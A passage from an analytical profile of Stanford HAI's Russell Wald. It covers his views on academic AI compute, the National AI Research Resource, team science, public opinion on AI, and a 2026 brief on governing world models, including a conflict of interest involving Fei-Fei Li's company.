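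As safeguards, the MAIRI plan would have required researchers to make detailed disclosures and undergo some background screening, and all members to accept common rules on privacy and data. HAI does not seem to have published similar conditions for its newer partnerships. They may exist in private agreements or in Stanford's general policies, but outsiders can't yet judge whether they are good enough.

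Working with foreign governments is also in some tension with Wald's concern about American competition with China. Under the 2022 paper's proposal, the United States would host MAIRI, choose its first members and probably appoint its chair, so cooperation would strengthen its lead. Landay's partnerships sound more equal, and an equal partner may use what it learns to compete with American companies or to work with Chinese ones. One could argue that Singapore and the Gulf states will get AI expertise somewhere, so the United States is better off if they get it from Stanford. That is plausible for teaching and published research, but less so for work involving sensitive data or scarce computing power.

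## What does Wald say universities should do in AI governance?

Wald wants universities to do enough of their own AI research to check companies' claims and advise governments, and he wants public money to pay for much of that research. He also thinks universities should organize research around larger teams and teach officials about AI before they have to regulate it. Most of this appears in papers he wrote with colleagues, so it is often hard to tell which ideas started with him.

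### The argument for public sector AI

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a brief Wald wrote with six others, argues that no university can now build a frontier AI system to match industry's, and that governments should pay to bring academics back into the field. Wald presented the same case on his own at a Stanford seminar in January 2025, so it seems safe to treat it as his view.

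The argument starts with the cost of building AI models. In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2023 it spent almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra. The paper also counted H100s, then Nvidia's best AI chips.

| Owner | H100 chips owned, ordered or planned in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,800,000 |
| Meta | 350,000 |
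| xAI | 100,000 |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | More than 10,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 |
| Harvard | 384 |
| Princeton | 300 |

Princeton bought less than a thousandth as many chips as Meta, yet it was one of the better-supplied universities. Academics with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight.

The gap has probably grown since. Industry's share of notable new AI models rose from 60% in 2023 to 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), a submission to the White House science office that Wald signed with seven others. The submission also puts private AI investment in the United States at $150.8 billion in 2024, but that appears to be the world total. The 2025 AI Index gave $109.1 billion for the United States. AI investment has now passed $1 trillion, according to AI Index findings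 that Stanford HAI published in November 2026, though that total may cover more kinds of spending than earlier counts.

Researchers tend to go where computing power and pay are greater. New AI PhDs were as likely to choose academia as industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to industry. Klyman and his co-authors compare the average US computer science professor's salary, $113,000, with the $335,000 in total compensation that a research scientist gets at a company like Meta. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets an average for a whole profession against pay at one of the richest employers, but industry clearly pays more.

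Established professors are leaving too. The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia to stay competitive* (2025), a report on Wald's seminar, puts the number of professors who left for industry in 2019 at 153 and credits a study in the New York Times. That number is probably a total for many years. It most likely comes from research by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, which the Times covered in 2019 and which tracked AI professors leaving North American universities from 2004 to 2018. If so, about ten professors left in an average year. It is unclear whether Wald or the reporter introduced the error.

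At the seminar, Wald also said that AI research has become less transparent, a point not made in the 2024 brief. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so as the work moves into companies, regulators and civil society have fewer ways to learn how AI systems behave. The brief raises concerns about the effect on politics. Large technology companies lobby heavily in Washington, and the brief suggests that a better-funded academia could be "a more neutral arbiter" of AI's drawbacks and benefits.

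"More neutral" is a fair description, though HAI also takes money from some of these companies. The claim that academia must play a leading role in developing frontier AI is harder to accept, because researchers can judge a system without building one. HAI's own researchers graded ten leading developers on transparency without training a rival model. Universities do need a lot of computing power to study some questions, such as how a change in training alters a large model's behavior, and to teach students to work on systems of that size. This is a good argument for giving them far more than eight chips each, but not for trying to match Meta.

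### A national resource for researchers

Wald's longest-running cause is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give academic researchers publicly funded computing and data. In August 2023 he published the article "We Must Pass the CREATE AI Act". The act would write NAIRR into law under the National Science Foundation, so it would no longer depend on temporary arrangements.

NSF began a pilot in January 2024, using government supercomputers and computing donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Klyman and his co-authors called the pilot an excellent start but said it needed much more money. Congress had still not passed the act in December 2025, when Stanford HAI's eight signatories again asked the government to write NAIRR into law and fund it fully. In July 2026 Wald and other colleagues were still calling NAIRR an NSF initiative, and by then wanted it to do more.

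A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year to serve all academics in the United States, roughly the computing cost of two models like Gemini Ultra. In 2024, Wald's co-authors cited a larger proposal, from the National Security Commission on AI, for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI. They noted that even this would be less than a tenth of what industry invests.

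They also calculated that industry outspent the government by more than 225 to 1 in 2021. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares AI investment by companies worldwide with academic AI funding from US agencies alone. A fairer ratio would still be very large.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has objected that a national resource could enrich the cloud companies. These companies own most of the computing power academics need, so the government might end up paying Amazon, Google and Microsoft to host research that is supposed to be independent of them. The resource would also make academics more used to those companies' products.

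In principle, the government could answer AI Now's objection by buying its own machines. HAI's 2021 blueprint for the resource, which Wald co-wrote, recommended using commercial cloud services at first while testing publicly owned ones. Klyman and colleagues cited the Swiss center as a model and warned that discounted computing from companies would not make up for a lack of in-house machines. But renting is quicker than building, and the pilot's reliance on donated computing suggests that AI Now was right to worry.

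### Team science

Wald and his co-authors think money alone will not be enough, because universities are badly organized for this kind of work. Like Landay, they favor "team science", which means large mixed research groups. Universities would have to change how they award tenure and credit, since they currently favor people who can point to work of their own.

The 2024 brief offers CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Google DeepMind as examples. CERN is the better one because governments pay for it and many universities share it. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows what a mixed team can achieve. But it fits poorly with the brief's argument that companies rush to market while academics can be patient, because DeepMind spent years on AlphaFold without an obvious product to sell.

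The December 2025 submission proposed a consortium of universities, government and companies that would share data, computing power, professional staff and foundation models built for open use. The consortium would set up dedicated laboratories modeled on SLAC, the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford. The signatories hoped these laboratories would also persuade talented researchers to stay in academia. They asked the government to require recipients of its AI development funding to make their software and datasets openly available.

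Companies may not agree to join on those terms. The signatories conceded that only industry can currently supply resources on the scale they wanted, which gives companies a strong position in negotiations over what to study and publish. Klyman and his co-authors had suggested a third kind of institution that might be easier to protect, a new generation of government-backed research organizations like RAND or the Los Alamos laboratory. But those organizations depend on government, and much of their work is secret.

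The proposal had to compete for the White House's attention because the science office received more than 12,000 comments, according to *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation* (McKenzie, 2026). Stanford adopted part of the idea itself five months later, when it merged HAI with Stanford Data Science.

### Teaching officials and supplying evidence

Universities can also help with governance without a supercomputer, for example by running courses like the congressional boot camp that Wald co-founded. Staffers draft bills and brief members of Congress, so even a small course can reach influential people, though HAI has not shown that the boot camp changed any legislation.

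In March 2025, Wald and six coauthors advised the White House on its AI Action Plan in Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information*. They recommended promoting open and scientific innovation, basing AI policy on evidence and equipping government leaders to deal with AI. Most academics would support these mild proposals, which also favor universities because they produce open research and much of the evidence.

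In an August 2026 interview with Stanford HAI, Wald said other universities and government agencies should copy the institute's practice of bringing together computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and policy experts. He reasoned that the problems of governing AI are not purely technical, so no single department can solve them.

Wald does not think teaching lawmakers always works. The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models* summarizes an April 2026 Politico feature in which he recalled warning Congress about large language models before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Congress ignored him, he said, and now many lawmakers do not know what a world model is.

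### China, public opinion and regulation

In the same feature, Wald compared the race to build robots with 5G mobile networks. He warned that if researchers make a breakthrough in world models, the United States will have given machines a brain but will lack the supply chains to build their bodies. This is more an argument for manufacturing policy than for universities, but competition with China has been one of his regular themes, and he had already cited national security when promoting NAIRR in Washington. He also discussed China's progress on the Technovation podcast in May 2025 and with Politico in May 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

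In *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* (The Washington Post, 2026), Wald and Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, reported that 84% of people surveyed in China were excited about AI, compared with 38% in the United States. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. They argued that public opinion decides whether a democracy can govern AI well and tell "real risk" from "manufactured panic".

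These figures need careful interpretation. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several surveys by outside organizations, including Ipsos. Such surveys tend to reach the more urban and connected part of China's population. Chinese respondents may also feel some pressure to sound enthusiastic about a technology that their government and employers are promoting. American distrust may be a reasonable response to weak regulation, in which case better regulation would do more to change it than better messaging.

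Wald has discussed regulation in public since at least August 2024, when Bloomberg interviewed him about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, but that does not mean Wald did. In the August 2026 interview, he said that rules for world models should depend on what a system does, and that testing should be more rigorous the closer the system comes to physical action or a decision that affects safety.

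### Governing world models

That approach comes from *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a brief that HAI published in July. Daniel Zhang, HAI's chief of staff, and Wald are the first two of its nine authors and are credited with equal contributions, so Wald is more clearly responsible for it than for the 2024 brief.

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, while a world model predicts what will happen in an environment if, for example, somebody opens a door. The authors used Li's division of world models into three types. Renderers produce images of a world, simulators model how it behaves, and planners choose what a machine should do in it. For a new hospital wing, a renderer could show the architects how it will look, a simulator could test how patients move through it, and a planner could guide a robot along its corridors. Renderers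 are the most commercially mature of the three, and planners are the least.

The brief's best idea is that governments should ask whether the simulated world is accurate enough for its purpose. A developer might train a self-driving car in a simulation that understates how easily cars skid in rain. The car would learn to drive too fast but still pass a test in the same simulation, so nobody would discover the mistake until the car was on a wet road. Neither checking the system's outputs nor limiting what it may do would catch this.

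No existing benchmark is good enough to approve a world model for uses where safety is critical, according to the authors. They also worried that:

- sensors in homes and workplaces could reveal people's health, habits and relationships
- courts would struggle to assign blame when a machine acts on a mistaken picture of its surroundings
- a few companies could control the scarcest data, which are records of what robots did and what happened next
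- cheaper autonomous weapons could help weaker militaries, and rival systems could misread each other in a crisis

In the interview, Wald said that errors in world models can injure or kill people, whereas errors in language models misinform them. He also feared that governments would come to depend on private simulations that they could not inspect or replace.

These are severe risks by most standards. Neither the brief nor the interview discusses the possibility that an advanced AI system might pursue its own goals against human wishes, which many AI safety researchers consider the most serious danger. That does not show that Wald dismisses it, but his phrase "manufactured panic", shared with Sajadieh, suggests he thinks some fears about AI are exaggerated.

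The paper argues that it is too early for rigid rules. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, develop ways to measure these systems while field tests continue. Independent evaluators should both choose the test conditions and run the tests. Developers should delete raw sensor data they no longer need, and machines should keep a time-stamped record of what they detected and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. An agency that buys a system based on the vendor's simulation should have the right to examine that simulation.

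The paper also says NAIRR should supply shared robot data and public simulation environments, much as Wald had wanted it to supply compute for language models. It does not really explain how to share such data widely without also helping the hostile militaries it warns about.

HAI called the brief the first comprehensive examination of how to govern world models. That is generous, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026) came out the same month.

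### Li's company

Li co-founded World Labs, which builds world models, and is its chief executive. The brief discloses her position in a footnote where the company first comes up and again in a disclaimer at the end, which adds that Nvidia and Google have given HAI money. A note under the table of the three types also credits the scheme to a post by Li on the World Labs blog.

This is a reasonable standard of disclosure, but the promise repeated in the disclaimer, that no outside entity sets HAI's research agenda or determines the results, does not cover Li. She is HAI's founding director, co-wrote the brief and heads a company that the brief's recommendations would affect.

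Some of those recommendations would suit World Labs. The brief names the company's product Marble as an example of a renderer, and it would let users judge a renderer for concept art by how convincing it looks. Shared public data would help a startup catch up with Google and Nvidia. Rules that depend on how a customer uses a model could also put more of the burden on the customer than on the developer. But independent testing and the right to inspect a vendor's simulations could be costly for any company in the business, including World Labs. Wald and HAI were also asking for similar measures before the brief, so Li's company need not be the reason for the recommendations.

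HAI was less careful when it promoted the brief. In the August interview, Li listed Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Tencent and unspecified "startups" as part of the market, and argued that a few rich companies might shut out the rest. The interview introduced her only as HAI's founding director and, unlike the brief, did not mention that she ran World Labs, one of those startups.

The brief then circulated in policy and academic circles. The Social Science Research Council's listing, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, reproduces its main points. Wald discussed the brief with three co-authors at a seminar on 30 September, which Stanford HAI announced in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026). Li was not listed as a speaker.
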